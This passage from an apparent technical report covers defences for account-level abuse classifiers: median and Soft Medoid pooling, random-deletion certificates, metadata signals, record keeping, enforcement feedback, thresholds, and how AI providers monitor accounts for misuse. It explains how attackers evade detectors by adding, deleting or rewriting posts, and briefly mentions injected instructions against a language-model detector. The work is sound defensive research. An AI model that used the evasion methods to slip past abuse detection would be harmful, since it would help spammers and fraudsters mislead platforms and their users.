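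The tests covered one appended post per account, but not multiple added posts, deleted or rewritten posts, profile changes or new connections. He et al. acknowledge that the defence is specific to new posts, and that ROBAD handles only English text and does not handle graph data.

An operator who trains a similar model can cover more cases by varying the attacked copies. Some copies should have one added post and others ten or 20, and the added posts should come from at least two generators. Testing on posts from a third generator, not used in training, would show whether the model has learned more than the patterns of the first two. The training data should also include attacked copies of honest accounts. Otherwise the model may learn to treat generated text as a sign of abuse and flag honest people who write with a language model. After training, the operator should run the attack again,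 and any posts that succeed can go into the next round of training.

### Pooling that resists outliers

Using the median of each entry in the post vectors, instead of the mean, limits how far one post can move the account vector. Adversarial training does not set such a limit. Suppose 20 posts have the value 0.7 in one entry, and the attacker manages to write a post with the value −10. The mean drops from 0.7 to 0.19, while the median, the middle value when all 21 are in order, stays at 0.7.

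Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the breakdown points of three rules. An attacker can move the mean this way with one added input, however many there were before, but needs half the inputs to do the same to the median. A trimmed mean discards a share α of the values at each end and averages the rest, so the attacker needs slightly more than a share α of the inputs. The model applies the rule to each entry of a vector separately.

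The gain is smaller for scores between 0 and 1, because they can't be extreme. The next table uses the same invented accounts, with malicious posts scored 0.7, harmless posts scored 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Pooling rule | Harmless posts needed to clear 20 malicious ones | Malicious posts before the classifier flags an account with 20 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean, a quarter off each end | 15 | 28 |
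| Median | 20 | 21 |

The median is better than the mean in both columns, but only because nearly all the posts on the malicious account are malicious. The median ignores posts that are in the minority, and on many accounts those are the abusive ones. For example, a reviewer with nine paid reviews that score 0.95 and ten ordinary ones that score 0.15 has a mean of 0.53, which is enough for a flag, but a median of 0.15. Median pooling therefore works much better for detecting spam bots than for detecting paid reviewers.

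For an account of the second kind, the model needs to find the incriminating posts and ignore the rest. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach Based on Critical Behavior Unit Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to malware that hides by inserting harmless-looking fragments into a program's record of behaviour. Its detector filters out these fragments by using only the units that matter most for its decision. The paper reports that the detector stayed effective as the attacker inserted more fragments, while the detection rates of other models fell. An account-level version would have to avoid flagging an honest user because of one misjudged post, as can happen with maximum pooling.

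### Evidence from graph models

Researchers have tested robust pooling more in graph models, where the inputs are an account's neighbours and an attacker's links are more likely to be outliers. The experiments used citation networks, where the model predicts a paper's topic from its words and the papers it is linked to.

Chen and colleagues first tested every way to add or remove one link at each paper in two such networks. Adding one link could change a standard graph network's prediction for about 80% of the papers in one network and 85% in the other, while removing one could do so for only about 14%. They then replaced the model's weighted mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which barely changed accuracy without an attack. On the Cora network, accuracy was 86.6% with the weighted mean, 87.0% with the median and 87.2% with the trimmed mean.

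To measure robustness, Chen and colleagues allowed the attacker to change one to five links and calculated

robustness = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

where p₁ is the accuracy after one change, p₂ after two, and so on. A model that was always right would score 15. When the attacker changed the target's own links on Cora, the standard model scored 2.05 and the median model 4.59. These are 14% and 31% of the maximum, so the median helped a good deal but the attack still succeeded most of the time. The attack, Nettack, chooses links with a simplified version of the standard graph network, so it did not adapt to the median.

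Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, propose a smoother rule, the Soft Medoid. It gives each neighbour's vector xᵢ a weight that shrinks as its total distance from the other vectors grows:

- dᵢ = the sum of the distances from xᵢ to all the other vectors
- wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−dⱼ / T)
- result = Σ wᵢxᵢ

T sets how much extra weight the rule gives to central vectors. A very high T gives the ordinary mean, and a T near zero selects the single most central vector. With T = 1 and four neighbours at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and −5, the −5 gets almost no weight and the result is 0.69, compared with a mean of −0.73. Geisler and colleagues prove that the breakdown point approaches one half for any fixed T.

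Geisler and colleagues combined the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion, which gives each paper more neighbours by adding indirect links. With only a few neighbours, the Soft Medoid can't easily distinguish an outlier from a normal neighbour, and a few added links make up half of the total. On the Cora ML network, they measured how many added links provably could not change a correct prediction. The average was 0.25 for a standard graph network and 0.89 for the most robust Soft Medoid model, which is still less than one link. Accuracy was 82.3% for the standard network and 77.0% for the most robust model. A milder setting reached 0.66 with no loss of accuracy.

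The same limit applies to accounts. In the earlier graph example, adding two neighbours cleared a bot that had three, and adding 151 cleared one that had 300. If the model used the median of the neighbours' values, the attacker would have to add three and 300. But the median makes it easier to frame an innocent user with many connections. In the earlier framing example, the user has a value of 0.3, each bot has a value of 1, and the model flags the user once the neighbours' combined value reaches 0.7. If the user has 300 neighbours with values of 0.3, the mean reaches 0.7 after 400 bots follow the user: (300 × 0.3 + 400 × 1) / 700 = 0.7. The median reaches 1 after 301, because the bots are then the majority.

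Adaptive attacks reduce the benefit further. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) built a separate attack for each of seven popular defences. These attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks that ignored the defence, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended model. One defence removed links between dissimilar papers, so an attacker only had to link similar ones. The first working attack on it took about half an hour to build. An attacker could get past a filter that drops posts unlike a user's earlier ones in the same way, by adding posts that resemble them.

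The Soft Median, a successor to the Soft Medoid, was among the few defences that kept part of their advantage. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves that the two have the same breakdown point. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) later compared models under adaptive attacks and also places the Soft Median among the three most robust, but reports that all of them failed badly as the attacker changed more links. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting links worked especially well against the Soft Median. On a social platform, an attacker can delete links by unfollowing people, so a test of robust pooling should include unfollowing as well as new followers.

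### A guarantee from random deletion

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated size can change a verdict. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain one for sequences by deleting items at random. Applied to an account, the method has four steps:

1. Delete each post with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Classify what remains with an ordinary classifier.
3. Repeat this many times and calculate s, the share of runs in which the classifier's label is "malicious".
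4. Flag the account if s is at least 0.5.

Suppose an attacker adds k posts. In each run, the chance that step 1 deletes all of them is pᵏ. When that happens, only a random part of the old history remains, and the classifier labels it malicious with the same probability as before, s. In every other run, at least one new post survives. The worst case is that the classifier then always answers "benign". So

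new vote ≥ s × pᵏ

and the account stays flagged as long as s × pᵏ is at least 0.5. With s = 0.8 and p = 0.9:

- four added posts: 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.525, so the flag is certain to stay
- five added posts: 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.472, so the guarantee ends

An attacker provably cannot change the verdict by adding four or fewer posts, whatever they contain, even if the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and the deletion method. A fifth post might change the verdict, because the proof doesn't cover it.

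Huang and colleagues also derive limits for other changes. The last column uses the same s and p.

| Change to k posts | Account stays flagged if | Number of posts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Adding them | s × pᵏ ≥ 0.5 | 4 |
| Removing them | 1 − (1 − s) / pᵏ ≥ 0.5 | 8 |
| Rewriting them | s − (1 − pᵏ) ≥ 0.5 | 3 |

If the attacker can mix all three, the guarantee covers three changes in total. It also covers only three added posts if the classifier reads a full window of the latest 20, because each new post then removes an old one. *RS-Del* counts the edits that turn the attacked sequence back into the original, so added posts appear in its formulas as deletions.

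Lowering the threshold extends the protection against evasion. At a threshold of 0.3, the same account stays flagged after nine added posts, but the classifier also flags more honest users. In tests on malware, Huang and colleagues changed the thresholds this way and raised the median guarantee for malicious files from 137 changed bytes to as many as 582 without lowering accuracy.

### What the guarantee costs

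At p = 0.9, each run uses about a tenth of the history. For an account with 20 posts, that is two posts on average and none in 12% of runs. The operator has to choose a label for an empty history. Labelling it "benign" seems fairer to new users, but it limits the guarantee for accounts with short histories. The table shows the most added posts the guarantee could cover if the classifier recognised the malicious account from any single remaining post.

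| Deletion probability | 20 posts: average number left | 20 posts: added posts covered | 200 posts: average number left | 200 posts: added posts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | the classifier never flags the account | 2 | 54 |

More deletion helps long histories but eventually harms short ones. The Yelp reviewers have a median of nine reviews, so most of them could get only a small guarantee. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for texts by setting the deletion probability according to length. It reports that the median number of altered texts covered by the guarantee rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the number of possible texts grows enormously with each additional edit.

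Deletion also destroys information about order and timing. VEWS checks for two edits to the same page within three minutes, but with a deletion probability of p = 0.9, the chance that both edits survive is 1%. The method therefore works better for classifiers that can recognise abuse in individual posts than for those that look for patterns between posts. The classifier also needs to train on histories with random deletions, because one trained on complete histories usually performs poorly on partial ones.

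This method takes a lot of computation. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 runs to classify each text and another 4,000 to calculate its guarantee with 95% confidence. An operator could limit the method to accounts near the threshold or to those where a wrong verdict would do the most harm.

There appears to be no published test of deletion certificates on account histories. The evidence comes from malware and single texts:

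- On one malware dataset, *RS-Del* deleted 99.5% of the bytes in each run and was still right 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary model. On another, deleting 99% lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.
- Against six published malware attacks, most of which made more changes than the guarantee covered, *RS-Del* had the lowest attack success rate in four cases.
- *CERT-ED* lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 5.2 percentage points when the researchers used the best deletion rate for each text dataset. The median guarantee was two changed words for short news items and eight for news articles with an average of 385 words.

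A first test on accounts could use the Wikipedia or Yelp data and treat each post as one item, so that a long post counts as a single change. The results should include how many accounts the method still classifies correctly after one, two and five added posts, and how many of those verdicts are guaranteed.

### Comparing the defences

No defence covers every attack surface, so the choice depends on which attacks succeeded in testing. The table includes the defences from earlier sections.

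| Defence | Attack surface covered | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Changes like those in the training data | Resisted most attacks on bank records | Needs new attacked histories as attacks change |
| ROBAD | One appended post | Highest F1 on Wikipedia and Yelp; no sign of an adaptive attack | Flags about half of honest Wikipedia editors and 28% of honest Yelp reviewers |
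| Fine-tuning defence | One appended post | Smallest drops on Yelp, but drops of 7.5% and 9.1% on Wikipedia | Repeated rounds of training |
| Mixup defence | One appended post | Drops of 0.9% to 4.5% | Needs attacked histories for training |
| Detector of attacked histories | Appended purchases | Right at least 96.7% of the time on balanced data | Mostly false alarms when attacks are rare |
| Median or trimmed mean | Added posts or links | Citation networks, without adaptive attacks | Misses accounts whose abuse is a minority of their posts |
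| Soft Medoid and Soft Median | Added links | Citation networks; Soft Median kept part of its gain under adaptive attacks | Soft Medoid took about eight times as long to train in one test; weak with few neighbours |
| Random deletion | A proven number of added, removed or rewritten posts | Malware and single texts | Thousands of runs per account, each on a small part of the history |
| Non-negative weights | Harmless additions | Spam filters | The model can't count good conduct in an account's favour |
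| LSABRE | Rewritten posts, perhaps injected instructions | 86.2% accuracy on TwiBot-20 accounts | Several language-model runs per account; flags 13% of humans |
| Nash-Detect | A spammer's choice of accounts | Lower spammer payoff than any single detector on two of three Yelp datasets | Needs an estimate of the harm from each missed review |

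## How to run the classifier on a platform

If a classifier relies partly on signals such as account age and follower count, an attacker has to spend time or money as well as change the text, because rewriting every post with a language model doesn't change those signals. Katyal tested how well a bot detector works with account metadata alone.

### Which signals to rely on

Katyal added a third random forest that combined the inputs of the metadata and text models described earlier. The metadata model used 24 features, including the number of accounts the user followed and the share of digits in the username. The text model used 12, such as the number of links and hashtags. The study covered 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of which were bots. The table compares the three models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

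| Model | Cross-validation | Test accounts, no attack | Bots' tweets rewritten | Text features replaced with human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Text | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Combined | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Both attacks changed only the text features, so they could not affect the metadata model's score. The constant score is therefore not evidence that metadata is hard to fake.

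Some of the metadata is easy to fake. Account age contributed most to the combined model's decisions, at 14% by a standard measure of importance, but the next four features, which together contributed 36%, all depend on how many accounts the user follows or how many posts they have liked. Judging from the reported averages, a typical human in the data followed about 400 accounts and a typical bot about 18. A bot's owner can easily make it follow more. A more demanding test would give the bots as many follows and likes as the humans have, then measure the AUC again.

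The test also leaves out accounts that an attacker has bought, stolen or aged before using them. For bought accounts, Katyal suggested looking for a sudden change in behaviour, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but did not test this.

The gap between the text and metadata models probably exaggerates the advantage of metadata. The text model used only surface features of one tweet per account, while HRNN uses up to 20 posts. Annotators labelled the accounts by reviewing their profiles, so the metadata may have influenced the labels the metadata model learned to predict. The data also dates from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verification badges, when a badge was still good evidence of a real person. A random forest that used only profile metadata was right on 81.9% of accounts in the newer TwiBot-20 dataset, compared with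 92.4% for Katyal's model.

Katyal concludes that metadata should be the main signal and text a secondary one. The results are at least a good reason to keep both. The paper's own test found a significant difference between the metadata and combined models (p = 0.008), although Katyal calls them statistically indistinguishable. At the default threshold, the combined model wrongly flagged nine of 416 humans and missed 32 of 314 bots, while the metadata model wrongly flagged 14 humans and missed 37 bots. Even the harsher attack barely affected the combined model.

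Katyal recommends checking classifiers already in use by removing the text features and seeing how much performance drops. If it drops a lot, the classifier is vulnerable to rewriting. An operator could repeat the check by removing follows, likes and other metadata that account owners can easily change. The check should cover quiet accounts separately, because all three of Katyal's models did worst on the accounts with the fewest posts.

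### Which records to keep

A classifier can't use a deleted post unless the platform keeps some data from it. Keeping the full text of every version is the most useful option for detecting abuse, but also the most intrusive. Some pooling rules require much less data.

In the earlier deletion example, the owner of an account with 15 malicious and five harmless posts avoided a flag under mean pooling by deleting six of the malicious ones. The deletions would not have worked if the platform had stored just two numbers, the sum of all the scores it had ever given the account's posts (11.0) and the number of posts scored (20). The mean would have stayed at 0.55, and the account would have stayed flagged. Maximum pooling and recency weighting each require only one stored number per account.

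The classifier can score each version of an edited post when the owner publishes that version, and keep the highest score. The owner then can't hide a scam link from the classifier by replacing it with a comment about the weather.

Keeping only the scores of deleted posts has drawbacks. After the operator retrains the classifier, the new model can't rescore those posts, so an account's total will mix scores from two models. A reviewer also can't check whether a deleted post was abusive, and the account's owner has nothing specific to dispute. A platform that plans to suspend accounts based on these scores should keep the text of the most incriminating posts until the appeal period ends.

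People also delete posts for good reasons, such as being harassed or starting a new job, and they expect the posts to be gone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right has exceptions, and the operator's lawyers would have to decide whether one of them covers deleted posts kept to detect abuse. Storing only a score is less intrusive, but a score linked to a person's account is still personal data.

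A time limit would reduce the conflict between detecting abuse and respecting users' deletions. In the 2021 data on Twitter deletions, accounts that deleted tweets every day tended to remove recent ones, while one-off clear-outs often removed much older tweets. A platform could keep copies only of posts that users delete within, say, 60 days of publication, and erase those copies after another 90 days. This would cover much of the daily deleters' activity and exclude many of the posts removed in one-off clear-outs. The platform should tell users about the rule and use the copies only to detect abuse.

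### How much feedback to give

An attacker can use a platform's enforcement decisions to train a surrogate classifier. Suspended accounts serve as examples labelled "malicious", and accounts that stay active for months serve as probable "benign" examples. These labels are more precise when the platform acts faster and more visibly.

Suppose an attacker publishes one post a day for three weeks. If the platform shows its verdict after every post, the attacker gets 21 verdicts, each linked to one new post. If it acts only once a week, the attacker gets three verdicts, each covering seven new posts. Weekly action slows the attacker down, but someone with 500 accounts would still get 500 verdicts a week. It also leaves some malicious accounts active for up to six days longer. An operator might therefore act at once against scams but wait before acting against accounts that only inflate follower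 counts.

A platform could also hide the restriction, for instance by showing an account's posts to fewer people without telling the owner. An honest user would then have no reason to appeal, and the operator would lose the appeals that reveal the classifier's mistakes.

EU law prohibits most secret restrictions. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they impose a restriction because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. The restrictions covered, listed in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, include removing or demoting posts, stopping payments, and suspending or closing an account. The duty applies even when the decision is automated.

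The exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content covers a good deal of spam. If a platform applied it automatically, an honest user whom the classifier mistook for a spammer would get no explanation. Sending a short notice with a way to appeal is safer whenever a classifier made the decision alone.

A notice can give specific reasons based on the user's behaviour without revealing the classifier's score. If the stated reason is that the user posted the same link 60 times in a day, an honest user has something to dispute. A score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 is of little use to an honest user, but it lets an attacker measure how close each attempt came. Having people decide appeals also limits what an attacker learns, because the outcome depends on a reviewer's judgement as well as the classifier's output.

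### Setting the threshold

Orenstein and Birman describe a false positive rate of about 13% as low and suitable for industrial use. This is the rate for LSABRE, their ensemble of language models, which found about 85% of the bots under attack. Half of the accounts in their test were bots. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 5% of them bots, and gets the same error rates:

- Correct flags: 5,000 × 0.85 = 4,250
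- Wrong flags: 95,000 × 0.13 = 12,350

Only about 26% of the flagged accounts would be bots. The next table shows how this percentage changes with the share of bots among the 100,000 accounts.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,500 | 6,500 | 87% |
| 20% | 17,000 | 10,400 | 62% |
| 5% | 4,250 | 12,350 | 26% |
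| 1% | 850 | 12,870 | 6% |

Write π for the share of bots, r for the share of bots the classifier finds and f for the false positive rate. Then

share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 5% of 100,000 accounts are bots and 90% of flags must be correct, the classifier can wrongly flag only about 470 of the 95,000 humans. This is a false positive rate of 0.5%, compared with LSABRE's 13%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but the classifier then also catches fewer bots.

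Human reviewers can correct the wrong flags, but at five minutes per account, checking all 16,600 flags would take one person about 1,380 hours, or 35 working weeks. Reviewing only the accounts that a second, independent system also flags would shorten the work. Katyal's metadata model found 88% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the humans. If its errors were unrelated to LSABRE's, the two systems would both flag about 3,750 of the bots and 416 of the humans, so 90% of the joint flags would be correct. The real percentage would almost certainly be lower, because both systems use profile metadata and would tend to make mistakes on the same accounts, such as new ones with few followers.

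The probability that a flagged account is malicious also determines which sanctions are reasonable. If p is that probability, a sanction does more good than harm when

p × (benefit of applying it to a bot) > (1 − p) × (harm of applying it to a human)

When the probability p that an account is a bot is 0.26, a measure is worth taking only if the harm it would do to a human is less than about a third of the benefit of applying it to a bot. A request to confirm a phone number or a temporary limit on posting links may meet this test, but suspension usually won't. If wrongly suspending a person did ten times as much harm as suspending a bot did good, p would have to be above 10/11, or 91%. An operator can therefore use a low threshold for mild, reversible measures and a much higher one for suspension, and have a person check each case before closing the account.

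An operator needs to adjust scores from a model trained on equal numbers of bots and humans before using them in this formula. If the model gives an account a 0.9 probability of being a bot, the odds are 9 to 1. On a platform with 19 humans for every bot, the operator should divide those odds by 19, which gives 9 to 19, or a probability of 0.32. The adjustment assumes that the model's probabilities were accurate on the balanced data.

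Reviewers also need to check some accounts that the classifier didn't flag, since a successful attack produces no flag. In the example, 750 of the 83,400 unflagged accounts are bots, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine. If a later sample of the same size contained 30, an attacker might have found a weakness, even if the number of flags had not changed.

### How AI companies judge accounts

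Companies that provide AI models also have to decide whether to judge single requests or whole accounts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic (2025) describes using classifiers on single inputs and summarising large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse.

On its *Cyber Safety* page about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. For some versions of the later GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI may check every request from an account, whatever the subject, if the account has recently sent a high volume of cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems consider risky. The checks end when recent activity no longer meets the criteria. OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks is not by itself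 a finding that they broke the rules.

This description suggests that the system counts recent risky requests instead of using mean pooling, which lets harmless items dilute harmful ones. Counting is harder on people whose legitimate work often looks risky, such as security researchers. OpenAI lets some of them apply for "trusted access", which is meant to reduce these interruptions for approved work.

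OpenAI's sanctions are graded and may begin with a delayed response while it runs more checks. If a business customer repeatedly exceeds the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI sends a warning email, and it ends the customer's access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can also make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

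One business account may serve thousands of people, so OpenAI asks customers to attach a stable identifier to each person's requests. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that doesn't supply identifiers can temporarily lose all access because of suspicious activity. If it does supply them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A platform with shared accounts faces the same problem, because if its classifier judges several people's posts together, the platform may punish all of them for what one person wrote.

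OpenAI's pages on these checks don't give the exact thresholds or the false positive rates. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that they can inconvenience legitimate users. The tenfold figure covers all the safeguards together, so it can't show how much the account-level checks contribute.

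Account-level monitoring also conflicts with promises to keep no data. Under "zero data retention", OpenAI does not keep a business customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them, and its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal but not the underlying text. The data would stay on systems the customer controls, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls, whereas Anthropic requires data logs.

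OpenAI could act on the safety signal but couldn't check the text behind it without the customer's help. The stored scores of deleted posts have the same drawback. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, a success rate of about 3%.

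These figures don't give a false positive rate. Users filed only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and many who were wrongly banned may not have appealed. The ban total isn't broken down by reason and may include bans for using Claude, Anthropic's model, from an unsupported country, which has little to do with detecting misuse. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of users.

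An account's history is also a poor guide when someone else takes over the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used a stolen API key, a credential that identifies a paying customer, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A classifier could not have inferred the thief's intentions from the customer's earlier requests, and a ban based on the thief's requests would have punished the victim. OpenAI distinguishes restrictions for suspected unauthorised access from safety suspensions and tells affected users to change their passwords and replace exposed keys. A social platform can likewise block new posts from a hijacked account at once and let the owner recover it without a violation on its record.
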